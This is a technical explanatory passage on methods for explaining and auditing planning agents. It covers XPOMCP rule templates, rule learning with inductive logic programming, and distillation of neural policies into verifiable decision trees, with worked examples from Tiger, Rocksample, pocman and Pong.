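The method is more useful when the expert doesn't already know the answer. In the velocity regulation problem, a robot follows a fixed path of eight segments, each of which is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible combinations, and the robot isn't told which one it faces. It repeatedly chooses to go slow, medium or fast. Going faster brings a higher reward, but a collision carries a penalty of 100. At full speed, the chance of a collision on each stretch is 2.8% in a clear segment, 11% in a lightly obstructed one and 25% in a heavily obstructed one.

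The robot's sensor reports an obstacle 44% of the time in clear segments, 79% in lightly obstructed ones and 86% in heavily obstructed ones, so it poorly distinguishes light from heavy obstruction.

Write p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities that the current segment is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. Mazzi and colleagues expected the robot to go fast only when it was fairly sure of a clear path. After planting a small error, they ran XPOMCP on 100 runs and got this rule in about 70 seconds:

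go fast exactly when p₀ ≥ 0.910, or p₂ ≤ 0.013, or both p₀ ≥ 0.838 and p₁ ≥ 0.132

Of the 3,500 decisions, 33 broke the rule, and XPOMCP flagged four of those 33 with a cut-off of 0.1. The collision risk in the table below follows from the probabilities in the previous paragraphs.

| Violation | p₀ | p₁ | p₂ | Collision risk | Distance | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.335 | 0.331 | 0.334 | 13% | 0.353 | Yes |
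| 2 | 0.261 | 0.461 | 0.278 | 13% | 0.309 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.671 | 0.198 | 0.131 | 7% | 0.172 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.678 | 0.228 | 0.094 | 7% | 0.139 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.196 | 0.029 | 5% | 0.041 | No |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.127 | 0.041 | 5% | 0.035 | No |
| 33 | 0.826 | 0.160 | 0.014 | 4% | 0.011 | No |

In the first two cases, the robot went fast while almost completely uncertain about what kind of segment it was in. In the next two, it rated a clear segment as most likely, but with much less confidence than usual. The researchers accept the unflagged violations as a consequence of describing a complicated policy with a short rule.

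The distances in the table are Hellinger distances, which measure how much two probability distributions differ:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √(Σ(√Pᵢ − √Qᵢ)²)

The sum runs over the possible states. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no state is possible under both. (The papers label it H², but the formula gives the distance, not its square.) Because of the square roots, the difference between 1% and 5% adds much more to the distance than the difference between 41% and 45%.

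Take the first violation, with a belief of (0.335, 0.331, 0.334). The nearest way to satisfy the rule is to reduce p₂ to 0.013 and divide the rest between p₀ and p₁ in the same proportions as before. This gives (0.496, 0.491, 0.013), and the distance is

√((0.016 + 0.016 + 0.215) / 2) ≈ 0.35

Nearly all of the distance comes from p₂. The other two ways to satisfy the rule are further away, at about 0.45 for the condition p₀ ≥ 0.910 and 0.40 for the combined condition. XPOMCP's figure of 0.3526 is slightly higher than the exact minimum of 0.3512, as expected from a method that checks 1,000 random beliefs instead of solving for the nearest one.

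### Templates that ask the wrong question

A violation may come from a flaw in the template, even when the agent has made no mistake. Mazzi gives an example on a modified path with one very short stretch. The first template allowed the robot to go fast when p₀ was high enough or p₂ was low enough, and the resulting rule failed on 6 of 370 steps. Three of these steps were on the short stretch, where the robot went slowly even though it was 88% to 96% sure that the way was clear. Going fast there adds little reward because the reward depends on distance, but the template did not include the length of the stretch.

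Mazzi excluded the short stretch and added a third condition that combined p₀ and p₁, which reduced the failures to two. The next version added a rule for going slowly, and the failures rose to 38. In 35 of these, the robot chose medium speed when the rule called for slow, including at least three steps where its belief was almost evenly split among the three kinds of segment. Mazzi concludes that POMCP accepts the risk of medium speed even with very little information, and suggests that designers who don't want it to take that risk could give it more particles.

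That may be right, but a template that can't distinguish slow from medium would produce a similar list. XPOMCP can't determine which explanation is correct, so the expert has to examine the steps and decide whether to change the agent or the template.

A badly wrong template is easier to spot. Mazzi and colleagues describe an expert who mistakenly writes that the robot should go fast when it is confident that a segment is very hard to navigate. The worst violation on the list would then be the robot going fast when it was 99% sure the path was uncluttered, which any reader would recognise as sensible.

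A template can also be too easy to satisfy. Mazzi tested one on Rocksample, the rover problem that Silver and Veness used for POMCP. The robot moves around an 11 × 11 grid with 11 rocks and can check any rock from a distance, but its sensor is less reliable at longer distances. The template allowed the robot to check a rock only if its distance was between v₁ and v₂ and its probability of being valuable between w₁ and w₂. The solver chose distances from 0 to about 12 and found no violations.

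The solver could widen both ranges until they covered every recorded check, so no trace could have produced a violation. The perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the rule describes the agent well. The distances still show that the robot checks rocks from almost the opposite corner of the grid, which supports Mazzi's conclusion that it doesn't move closer first.

The quality of an explanation therefore depends heavily on the person who writes the template. Alternatively, a program could learn the form of the rule from the traces as well.

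### Beliefs missing from the traces

A rule covers situations that the agent may never have met. In the velocity regulation rule, p₂ ≤ 0.013 is enough by itself to permit full speed, so the robot can go fast when it is 99% sure that the segment is lightly obstructed, where the chance of a collision is about 11%. The expert presumably didn't intend this. The robot could hardly reach such a belief with a sensor that barely distinguishes light from heavy obstruction, so nothing in the trace led the solver to exclude it.

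This also affects the distances. The belief nearest to the first violation, (0.496, 0.491, 0.013), gives almost even odds that the path is obstructed and has a collision risk of 7%. So a decision can appear closer to the rule than it is to the robot's normal behavior.

Mazzi handles the gaps by computing two versions of each rule. The strict version sets the thresholds as close as possible to the decisions the rule is meant to describe, and the loose version sets them as far away as the trace allows. In the five-step Tiger example, with the 90% requirement, the strict threshold is 0.97 and the loose one is just above 0.9. The thresholds consistent with the trace lie between these two values.

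An extension called Active XPOMCP is designed to narrow the interval. It runs the planner in a modified simulator that returns unlikely but possible observations, to push the agent towards beliefs between the two versions. On velocity regulation, ten of these runs gave rules about as accurate as those from 60 or more ordinary runs. An inspector who has only a log can't generate such runs, but can still report both thresholds instead of one.

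Even the active version left some behaviour unexplained. When Mazzi compared its rules with the agent's choices, they reached an F1 score of at most 0.79, against 0.71 for rules from ordinary traces. The robot sometimes chose a lower speed where the rule predicted full speed. By contrast, the rule with 33 violations agreed with 99% of the decisions in its trace. That figure is higher because it comes from the same trace the solver used to fit the rule and includes every step where the robot had no reason to go fast. Measuring fidelity on new runs, and reporting it separately for the action the rule describes, would give a better test of such a rule.

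### Choosing the distance cut-off

For Tiger, the researchers could tune the cut-off against known errors, and the best values ranged from 0.045 to 0.064. For velocity regulation, they chose 0.1 after looking at the distances, and Mazzi recommends the same value as a rule of thumb.

The choice of cut-off made little difference in the velocity regulation table, where any value between 0.042 and 0.138 would flag the same four decisions. It could matter more in other problems, because the Hellinger distance measures the difference between beliefs and ignores how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose a Tiger rule requires 96.6% confidence and the agent opens a door at 90%. The distance is 0.096, so a cut-off of 0.1 would not flag the decision, although the chance of meeting the tiger has roughly tripled, from 3.4% to 10%.

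When a template covers a single action, the procedure also seems to flag only cases where the agent wrongly takes that action, not cases where it wrongly fails to take it. If the robot goes slowly when the rule calls for full speed, its belief already satisfies the rule's conditions, so its distance from the nearest satisfying belief should be close to zero. The step would be listed as a violation, but no reasonable cut-off would flag it. An inspector looking for missed opportunities as well as reckless actions would need to read the whole list.

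### When errors become the rule

The solver maximizes the number of decisions the rule fits, whether or not those decisions are good. If the agent repeats a mistake often enough, the best fit may be a threshold that treats the mistake as normal. In the five-step Tiger trace, if the expert had not set a minimum for the threshold, one more door opened at 0.85 would make the solver choose a threshold of 0.85. The agent's correct decision to listen would then become the exception.

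Rocksample is a larger example. A robot earns 10 for sampling a valuable rock and is penalized for sampling a worthless one. Under the template, the robot should sample exactly when it is standing on a rock it hasn't collected and the probability that the rock is valuable is at least u. The planted fault was too few particles, which also means fewer simulations per decision.

A sample is unsafe if the robot took it when its confidence was below u. In the thesis, Mazzi let the solver choose any value for u, but in the 2023 article, Mazzi and colleagues added a hard clause requiring u to be at least 0.8.

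| Particles | u with no minimum | Unsafe samples | u with minimum of 0.8 | Unsafe samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262,144 | 0.835 | 0 | 0.835 | 0 |
| 131,072 | 0.818 | 0 | 0.818 | 0 |
| 65,536 | 0.827 | 0 | 0.827 | 0 |
| 32,768 | 0.790 | 0 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 16,384 | 0.797 | 5 | 0.801 | 15 |
| 8,192 | 0.708 | 7 | 0.800 | 35 |
| 4,096 | 0.620 | 58 | 0.800 | 135 |
| 2,048 | 0.627 | 70 | 0.801 | 237 |

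The first three rows agree, which suggests that both analyses used the same or very similar traces. With 2,048 particles, the list of unsafe samples is more than three times as long when the expert sets a minimum. Without a minimum, the solver accepts most of the careless samples as part of the agent's policy. The resulting rule may accurately describe a poor agent, but an inspector who looked only at the list of exceptions would think the agent much safer than it was.

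The threshold falls from 0.835 to about 0.62 as the number of particles shrinks, so an inspector could detect the problem by comparing it with the threshold from a well-configured planner. The thresholds in velocity regulation also loosened as the researchers made the planted error larger. The confidence in a clear path needed for full speed fell from 0.910 to 0.828, and the tolerated chance of heavy obstruction rose from 0.011 to 0.070. XPOMCP still flagged 171 decisions in the worst case, in which 31 of 100 runs failed, but it was comparing them with a laxer rule.

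XPOMCP can miss even a single error when the trace is short. Mazzi and colleagues also ran their velocity regulation template on a trace of 350 steps, which included a decision to go fast at the belief (0.678, 0.228, 0.094). In the longer trace, a decision at this belief had a distance of 0.139, and XPOMCP flagged it. In the shorter one, the solver set the threshold for p₀ in the combined condition at 0.714 instead of 0.838, which reduced the distance to 0.029, and XPOMCP did not flag the decision.

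Hard minimums protect against this only if the expert knows where to set them. In Tiger, the rewards make 90% an obvious choice, but in a larger problem the expert may be hoping to learn the right threshold from the trace.

### Testing without a known answer

Tiger is the only tested problem small enough to calculate an exact optimal policy, so the near-perfect detection scores apply to a problem with two hidden states and three actions. For velocity regulation, the researchers examined the flagged decisions by hand, which can reveal false alarms but not how many errors XPOMCP missed among the other 3,496 decisions. The template also covers only full speed, so it could not detect a poor choice between slow and medium.

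In Rocksample, some of the samples labeled unsafe may not have been mistakes. The 2023 article gives the penalty for sampling a worthless rock as 100, while Mazzi's thesis gives it as 10 in one place and 100 in another. If the penalty is 100, sampling at 83.5% confidence loses about 8 on average, and even the planner with the most particles was behaving badly. If it is 10, which seems more likely, sampling at 62% confidence gains 2.4 on average. That decision is less reckless than the label suggests, although the robot could have done better by checking the rock again first, since checks are free.

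The researchers also tested their rules indirectly. They used the rules to block actions while the planner ran and measured whether the agent earned more reward, both on these problems and on one about a robot with a limited battery.

Mazzi acknowledges that the anomalies found in all these tests were bugs, because the researchers had planted the errors and written templates they believed to be good. In practice, a planner might also break a rule because it has found a better strategy than the expert had in mind, and XPOMCP would list those decisions in the same way. Mazzi considers finding such strategies one of the most important uses of the method, but says that it is hard to measure and that the search for suitable test cases was still under way.

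## Learning the form of the rules with inductive logic programming

XPOMCP finds the numbers in a rule, but an expert has to decide beforehand what the rule looks like. Inductive logic programming (ILP) automates part of that work. The expert supplies a vocabulary of features that may describe a situation and actions the agent can take. The learner then works out which features belong in the rule for each action and how to combine them.

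Much of the research applying ILP to traces comes from the University of Verona, where Mazzi and colleagues also developed XPOMCP. In *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs*, Meli, Castellini and Farinelli (2024) learned rules from POMCP. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learned rules from trained agents, including neural networks, and proposed four ways to measure the results.

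### The language of the rules

Both teams write their rules in answer set programming (ASP), a language in which a program is a list of logical rules. Each rule has a conclusion, called the head, and a list of conditions, called the body. Meli and colleagues give this example for Rocksample, the rover problem:

`sample(R) :- guess(R,V), V > 60`

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the capital letters are variables. The robot can sample rock R if the probability V that R is valuable is above 60%. Suppose the robot gives rock 1 a 50% chance of being valuable and rock 2 a 70% chance. An ASP solver adds the conclusion `sample(2)` to these facts. The result is an answer set, a smallest set of statements that satisfies all the rules. A program can have several answer sets if one of its rules offers a choice, such as "check up to two of these rocks". A weak constraint ranks the options, for example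 by preferring the nearest rock.

A learning task has three parts:

- Background knowledge is what the learner can take for granted. Here it is little more than the range of each variable, such as 0 to 100 for a probability.
- The search space contains every rule the learner may consider.
- The examples are the recorded steps that the rules should explain.

### From a recorded step to an example

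Meli and colleagues illustrate the conversion with a tiny version of Rocksample. The robot stands in the corner of a 2 × 2 grid. Rock 1 is one step north, rock 2 is diagonally opposite, and each has a 50% chance of being valuable. The robot checks rock 1. This step becomes an example with three parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Included | `check(1)` |
| Excluded | `check(2)` |
| Context | Both rocks at 50%; rock 1 one step away, rock 2 two steps away; no rocks sampled |

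Other examples with the same context exclude sampling and each of the four moves. A set of rules covers an example if the rules and the context together have an answer set that contains everything the example includes and nothing it excludes.

Excluding an action treats it as wrong in that situation, although the robot may have had two good options and picked one. Meli and colleagues partly address this problem with a second round of learning. For example, the first round might give the rule "check a rock that is at most 50% likely to be valuable", which allows either of two rocks. The second round compares the rock the robot checked with the one it could have checked, and adds a preference for the nearer one.

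### How ILASP searches

Both teams use ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs). *Inducing game rules from varying quality game play* (2020) outlines how it works. ILASP generates every possible rule up to a certain length, gives each rule an on-off switch, and uses an ASP solver to choose which rules to switch on. It returns the shortest rule set that covers the examples.

Real traces rarely fit a short set of rules perfectly. *A Model-Oriented Approach for Lifting Symmetries in Answer Set Programming* (2022) explains that the user can give each example a penalty, which applies if the rules leave that example uncovered. ILASP then looks for the rules with the lowest total of length and penalties. Suppose each penalty is 1, and a robot that normally waits for 90% confidence once samples a rock at 60%. A separate rule for that step would add several conditions to avoid a penalty of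 1, so ILASP leaves the step uncovered. But if the robot makes the same mistake often enough, adding a rule for it lowers the total. Common errors can therefore end up in the learned rules, a weakness XPOMCP shares.

The search grows quickly with the number of possible conditions. If a rule can have at most four conditions, each action has 6,195 possible rule bodies when there are 20 conditions to choose from, and 102,090 when there are 40. A numeric variable can add many conditions because each threshold counts separately, as in "V ≤ 50" and "V ≤ 60".

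Meli and colleagues kept the search manageable by allowing at most four features in a rule and learning each action separately. For Rocksample, the search space had about 29,500 rules, and ILASP took about six minutes to learn from 8,487 recorded steps. For pocman, the partially observable version of Pac-Man, the search space had about 21,000 rules, and ILASP took 48 seconds to learn from 43,055 examples. Pocman's vocabulary had only one kind of action, moving in some direction, so ILASP had far fewer learning tasks to solve.

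### The rules for Rocksample

For the Rocksample rules, Meli and colleagues ran POMCP 1,000 times on a 12 × 12 grid with four rocks. They kept the 492 runs that earned more than average. ILASP's rules for the robot included these:

- Sample the target rock when standing on it, if it is at least 90% likely to be valuable.
- Check the target rock if it is at most 50% likely to be valuable.
- Check a rock when standing on it, if it is at most 80% likely to be valuable.
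- Leave the grid after sampling at least a quarter of the rocks, if an unsampled rock is at most 40% likely to be valuable.

The last rule is easy to misread. It requires only one poor rock, because in ASP a variable that appears only in the conditions means "at least one". With four rocks, the rule would let the robot leave after sampling one, even if two of the others were almost certainly valuable. The paper's paraphrase applies the "quarter" to unsampled rocks, but the feature counts sampled ones.

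The rules use the term "target", but POMCP has no such variable. ILASP cannot invent new terms, so the researchers added this one to make the rules shorter. They labelled each step with the rock that the robot sampled next, so the label isn't evidence that the planner had already chosen that rock.

Choosing only the better runs makes sense for researchers who want good advice for a planner, but it is a serious flaw in an audit, because the discarded runs are the most likely to contain the agent's mistakes. An inspector should learn rules from all the runs, or learn them separately from the good and bad runs and compare the two sets.

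### What the vocabulary leaves out

Silver and Veness had written their own advice for both problems. In Rocksample, their robot checks an uncertain rock only if it has checked that rock fewer than five times. In pocman, the agent avoids changing direction. ILASP could not learn either rule because Meli and colleagues included no features for past actions. When a feature is missing, ILASP builds the best rules it can from the others, and the only sign of the problem may be a large share of uncovered examples.

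In Rocksample, the rules covered between 57% of the examples, for moving east, and 85%, for checking a rock. (The paper sometimes calls these figures the share *not* covered, but it gives more weight to rules with higher figures, which only makes sense if they are the share covered.)

High coverage can also be misleading. The rule for pocman covered 98% of the examples, but it lets the agent move in any direction without a wall if the chance of a ghost within six steps is at most 50%. At a junction with no ghosts nearby, the rule allows every open direction. The 98% therefore shows that the agent seldom moved towards a likely ghost, but an inspector could not use the rule to predict where the agent would go.

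### Four measures for learned rules

Veronese and colleagues wanted measures that don't depend on asking people whether they like an explanation. They proposed four:

| Measure | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Activation rate of action a | steps where the agent took a and the rules gave a ÷ steps where the agent took a | Rules and agent |
| Feature coverage of feature f | conditions that use f ÷ all conditions in the rules | Features within the rules |
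| Syntactic distance for action a | 1 − \|B₁ ∩ B₂\| ÷ \|B₁ ∪ B₂\|, where B₁ and B₂ are the two sets of rule bodies for a | Wording of two rule sets |
| Semantic distance in context c | 1 − \|A₁ ∩ A₂\| ÷ \|A₁ ∪ A₂\|, where A₁ and A₂ are the two answer sets in c | Conclusions of two rule sets |

The syntactic distance is an average over actions, and the semantic distance is an average over contexts. If one rule set allows "forward" and "load" in a context and another allows only "load", the semantic distance for that context is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

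Their first experiment uses Intersection, a driving simulator in which a neural network controls a car that has to cross a junction among other vehicles. The car can slow down, speed up or keep its speed. According to the learned rules, its choice depends mainly on the distance to crossing vehicles, and it speeds up only when nothing is in the way. The activation rate was high for slowing down and speeding up, but lower for keeping speed. The researchers suggest that the car kept its speed in too many different situations for a few rules to describe.

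The second, RWARE, is a simulated warehouse where two robots deliver requested shelves. The warehouse measures 11 × 10 cells and has 32 shelves, and each robot sees only the 7 × 7 area around it. Under one learned rule, a robot goes forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

As the robots trained, the activation rate of their full rule sets rose from around 8% to almost 30%. Veronese and colleagues treat this as a sign that the rules increasingly match the robots' behaviour. But even 30% is low for an explanation, since the rules don't account for most of what the robots do. The rules may account for even less than 30%, because the paper defines the rate for a full rule set as the sum of the rates for its actions. If the 30% adds up the rates for the robots' four actions, the average rate per action is under 8%.

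Loading a shelf had a much higher rate than moving. The researchers say this is because a robot can often replace one movement with others, such as a right turn with three left turns, but nothing can replace loading. Another possible cause is that the vocabulary gives the directions of shelves and goals but not the direction the robot is facing. If "north" is a fixed direction in the warehouse, as the name suggests, the rule about going forward is right only when the robot faces north.

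The activation rate also doesn't count steps where the rules call for an action the agent didn't take. Suppose a robot loads a shelf 40 times and the rules call for loading at 30 of those steps. The rate is 75%, even if the rules also call for loading at hundreds of steps where the robot did something else. A rule to load in every situation would score 100%. An inspector therefore also needs to know what percentage of the time the agent took an action when the rules called for it.

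### Comparing features and agents

Feature coverage is easy to calculate by hand. In the rules the paper prints for one RWARE robot, features appear 24 times, not counting numerical comparisons. Ten of these concern what the robot is carrying (42% coverage), eight concern requested shelves (33%), three concern the other robot (12.5%) and three concern the goal (12.5%).

A feature can appear often without mattering much, so Veronese and colleagues also tested each feature's importance more directly. They randomly changed the values of one feature at a time, for example from "carrying a requested shelf" to "carrying another shelf", and recalculated the activation rate. Changes to what the robot was carrying and to requested shelves lowered the rate most, and changes to the other robot's position lowered it least. This test shows which features the rules depend on, but the neural network may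 still use features that the rules leave out.

In the third experiment, Simple Adversary, two defenders try to stay close to one of two landmarks and keep an attacker away from it. The attacker doesn't know which landmark is the right one. One defender's rule is to move down if the attacker is at most 10 units below it. Late in training, the activation rates for the attacker's up and down moves fell to zero. The researchers found that the attacker rarely moved vertically by then, because the landmarks were often almost level. A rate of zero may therefore mean only that the agent seldom takes the action.

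The two distance measures do not always change together. In RWARE, the conclusions of the two robots' rules became more similar for every action except turning right, but the syntactic distance between the rules hardly fell. Syntactic distance compares whole rule bodies, so it counts "at most one cell away" and "at most two cells away" as completely different.

In Simple Adversary, the two defenders' rules differed from each other almost as much as from the attacker's. Veronese and colleagues think the defenders had learned to cover different landmarks. That is plausible, but some of the difference may come from the rule learner when the rules match a small share of an agent's decisions. Learning rules twice from separate traces of the same agent and measuring how much they differ would be a useful check.

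Activation rates for the RWARE rules generally fell in tests on harder warehouses, including one with 80 shelves, but the rate for loading stayed fairly high. An inspector could therefore trust the loading rules more than the movement rules when the task changes.

### Giving the rules back to the planner

Meli and colleagues learned rules mainly to help planners search. In their version of POMCP, an action that the rules suggest starts as if it had already succeeded in 10 simulations. When a simulation leaves the search tree, POMCP is also more likely to pick suggested actions, depending on how well their rules covered the examples. Every other action can still be picked, so the planner can choose against a bad rule if it runs enough simulations.

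With the rules, POMCP needed only 1,024 simulations per step on the 12 × 12 grid to match its score with 32,768 simulations without them. This cut the time per step from about 1 second to 0.1 seconds. The same rules, learned with four rocks, also raised the average score on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 rocks from 9.83 to 13.99. Silver and Veness's handwritten advice scored 16.32 but took 34 seconds per step, compared with 16 seconds for the learned rules.

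In pocman, neither learned nor handwritten advice made much difference to POMCP's score. But the learned rules helped DESPOT, an online planner that uses upper and lower estimates of its future reward. When DESPOT had a crude upper estimate, replacing its equally crude lower estimate with the learned rules raised its score on a small map from 2.67 to 53.42.

Meli and colleagues then learned rules from worse traces, which POMCP had produced with only 1,024 simulations per step. The new rules made any rock within two steps a target, however unlikely it was to be valuable. POMCP performed almost as well with these rules as with none, because it could still choose actions they didn't suggest. When the researchers restricted it to the suggested actions once a simulation left the search tree, its performance collapsed.

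Having more traces didn't always help either. The rules learned from 60% of the original traces guided POMCP worse than those learned from 40%. They made any unsampled rock a target if its chance of being valuable was at *most* 80%, which sent the robot towards bad rocks. Anyone who knows the task can spot this error by reading the rule, but the distance between rules doesn't reliably reveal it. Measured as the share of conditions that two rules don't have in common, the distance from this target rule to the final one was 57%, compared with 75% for the better rule learned from 40% of the traces.

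*Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (Veronese, Meli and Farinelli, 2025) adds time to the rules. A persistent macro-action is one action repeated over several steps. ILASP learns rules for when the agent starts repeating an action and when it continues. In Rocksample, for example, the robot starts moving south when a rock in that direction is more than 60% likely to be valuable, and continues while this remains true.

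These rules covered 83% to 99% of their examples, compared with 57% to 73% for the earlier movement rules. However, the examples came only from stretches where the agent repeated an action, which are probably easier to describe. In Rocksample, POMCP scored similarly with the macro-actions and with the earlier rules, but took less time per step with the macro-actions.

Macro-actions gave mixed results for DESPOT in pocman. With a better upper estimate, on a small map with aggressive ghosts and little food, they scored 21.21, compared with 12.98 for handwritten advice. On a larger map, macro-actions scored 12.87 and handwritten advice scored 16.30. Veronese, Meli and Farinelli report only 6.71 for the earlier rules on the small map, but Meli and colleagues had reported 17.56 for what appears to be the same test. The advantage of macro-actions over the earlier rules may therefore be much smaller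 than it appears in the newer paper.

If a planner scores better when given the rules, this shows that the rules contain useful guidance for the task. It is weak evidence that they describe the agent they came from, since a rule could improve a planner precisely because it differs from what the planner did before. The rules also do not make the new planner readable, because its search can still override them.

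### When to write a template instead

ILP is most useful when nobody knows which features matter, or when the expert suspects that the agent has found a strategy of its own. A template is better for checking a known requirement, such as "go fast only when at least 90% sure that the path is clear". If the agent goes fast at 70%, ILASP could learn a rule that describes this behaviour accurately, but its output would not flag the violation. ILASP can accept requirements as examples of forbidden behaviour, but neither Meli and colleagues nor Veronese and colleagues used it that way.

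Templates also suit inspectors who have few traces. An expert who writes "sample when the probability is at least u" has already ruled out the opposite rule, "sample when the probability is at most u", so the traces are needed only to set u. The threshold in a template can also be more precise, because ILASP works with whole numbers and the pocman vocabulary rounds probabilities to the nearest 10%. XPOMCP also measures how far each exception is from the rule, which helps an inspector decide what to examine first. ILASP reports how many examples its rules failed to cover, but not by how much.

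An inspector could also combine the two methods. ILASP would propose rules from half of the traces, and an expert would remove conditions that make no sense and add any safety requirements. XPOMCP would then fit the thresholds to the other half and list the exceptions. The expert would still have to choose the vocabulary, but would no longer have to guess the form of every rule.

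## Distilling a neural policy into a decision tree

Rule templates and ILP work from a log of what an agent did. If developers can also run the agent, they can see what it does in situations the log doesn't cover and train a smaller model to copy its policy. Researchers call this distillation. The original agent, usually a neural network, is the teacher, and the copy, often a decision tree, is the student. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as "is the ball's height below 0.4?", in which every branch ends in an action.

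Most of the methods below build their trees with CART (Classification and Regression Trees). This standard algorithm chooses the test that best separates the recorded actions, splits the data by the result, and repeats this on each part.

### Why copying recorded actions fails

Training the student to predict the teacher's actions from the teacher's recorded states works badly over many steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why. The student learns only from states that the teacher reached, so its first mistake may take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further away.

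Suppose the student chooses the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the student's total penalty can exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that mistake can affect. With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, the extra penalty can reach 10, although the student would average only 0.1 mistakes if it stayed in the teacher's states. With T = 1,000, the extra penalty can reach 1,000, which is the maximum penalty at every step.

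More recordings of the teacher may not improve the student. Ross and colleagues trained a student to steer a racing kart from a human's laps on a track with no barriers. The kart kept falling off the track however many laps they added, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The student often ended up right against one and stayed there, because it had no examples of how to get unstuck.

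### Asking the teacher about the student's states

Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the teacher's answers in the states that the student reaches.

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and train a first student on them.
2. Run the student and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher which action it would take in each of those states.
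4. Add the answers to all the earlier examples and train a new student on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, and keep the student that does best in a separate test.

The kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, and the Mario student learned to get past obstacles. The teacher in Mario was a planner with access to the game's internal state, so the teacher doesn't have to be a neural network. DAgger needs to query the teacher, so an inspector who has only a log can't use it.

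The method comes with a performance bound:

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + O(1)

Here J is the expected total cost over T steps, and O(1) is an amount that doesn't grow with T. The error rate ε is now that of the best student the chosen kind of model allows, measured on states that the students reached. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

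### Weighting states by what is at stake

DAgger treats all mistakes alike, so a tree may use many of its tests on states where the choice hardly matters. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, wanted smaller trees because they are easier to verify. Their algorithm, VIPER, adds a weighting step:

1. Run the current student several times and record the states. In the first round, run the teacher instead.
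2. Label each state with the teacher's action and add it to the dataset.
3. Give each state s the weight w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). V(s) is the total reward the teacher expects from that state, and Q(s, a) is its Q-value for action a. The weight is therefore the loss from taking the worst action.
4. Draw a new training set from the dataset, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
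5. Fit a tree to the new set with CART.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

Suppose a delivery robot can either drive on or brake. The teacher policy brakes on wet floors, where braking makes little difference, and at the top of a staircase, where it prevents a fall. The dataset contains 100 steps.

| Situation | Steps | Teacher's action | Value of driving on | Value of braking | Weight per step | Total weight |
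|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear floor | 60 | Drive on | 10 | 9 | 1 | 60 |
| Wet floor | 30 | Brake | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Staircase | 10 | Brake | −90 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

A tree with room for one test can check for a wet floor or for a staircase, but not both. Without weights, CART chooses the wet-floor test because it lets the tree match 90 of the 100 decisions, but the robot then drives down the stairs. With weights, staircase steps make up about 93% of the new training set, so CART chooses the staircase test. This tree matches only 70 decisions, but its 30 mistakes add up to a loss of 15, compared with 1,000 for the wet-floor tree's ten mistakes.

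The staircase tree performs better but describes the teacher less accurately. An inspector who read it as an explanation would conclude that the robot never brakes on wet floors. Bastani and colleagues give an extreme case, in which the teacher walks left along a corridor and turns off just before the end to collect a reward. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the turning, but earns nothing. One that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, but finds a reward nearly as large at the other end. VIPER's weights favour the second student, which suits a developer who plans to replace the network with the tree, but not someone who wants to understand the network.

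When the teacher always takes the action with the highest estimated value, VIPER's weight equals the importance score that Amir and Amir used to select video clips. A single disastrous action can therefore inflate both.

The corresponding bound is

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + Tε + Õ(1)

J is now the negative of the expected total reward, and Õ(1) ignores slowly growing logarithmic terms. The factor u is gone because ε already weights each mistake by how much reward it could lose. A student that is accurate in the critical states therefore gets a bound that grows with T, while DAgger's bound can still grow with T². However, the proof requires a convex loss function, roughly one with no false minima, and decision trees don't have one. Strictly, the bound applies to a related algorithm called Q-DAgger, and VIPER is a practical adaptation without the guarantee.

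### Tree sizes and rewards

Bastani and colleagues extracted trees for four tasks. The sizes below count both tests and final actions as nodes.

| Task | Nodes | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (move a cart while balancing a pole on it) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong (keep a ball in play against a wall) | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

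The rewards of 200, 250 and 21 are the maximum possible. In Atari Pong, DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, about ten times as many as VIPER. Both methods needed far fewer nodes to score 20, with VIPER using 127 and DAgger 3,459.

The Atari teacher network played from images, but the tree received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as numbers. The tree can therefore show when the network moves the paddle, but not how the network finds the ball on the screen.

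### Proving properties of a tree

A tree divides the possible states into regions and assigns an action to each region, so a solver can analyze all the states at once. Bastani and colleagues used a solver this way to check three properties.

The first was correctness in toy Pong, which means never missing the ball. The test was whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps. Both the tree and the physics of the game follow linear formulas within each region, so this condition can be written as a long list of linear inequalities. Z3, the solver that XPOMCP also uses, then searched for a starting position that would violate it.

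The decision tree had scored perfectly in 50 test runs, but the solver Z3 found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball when it started near the edge of the screen. The researchers added a test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that situation, and Z3 then proved that the tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle slightly also solved the problem. Each check took less than five seconds.

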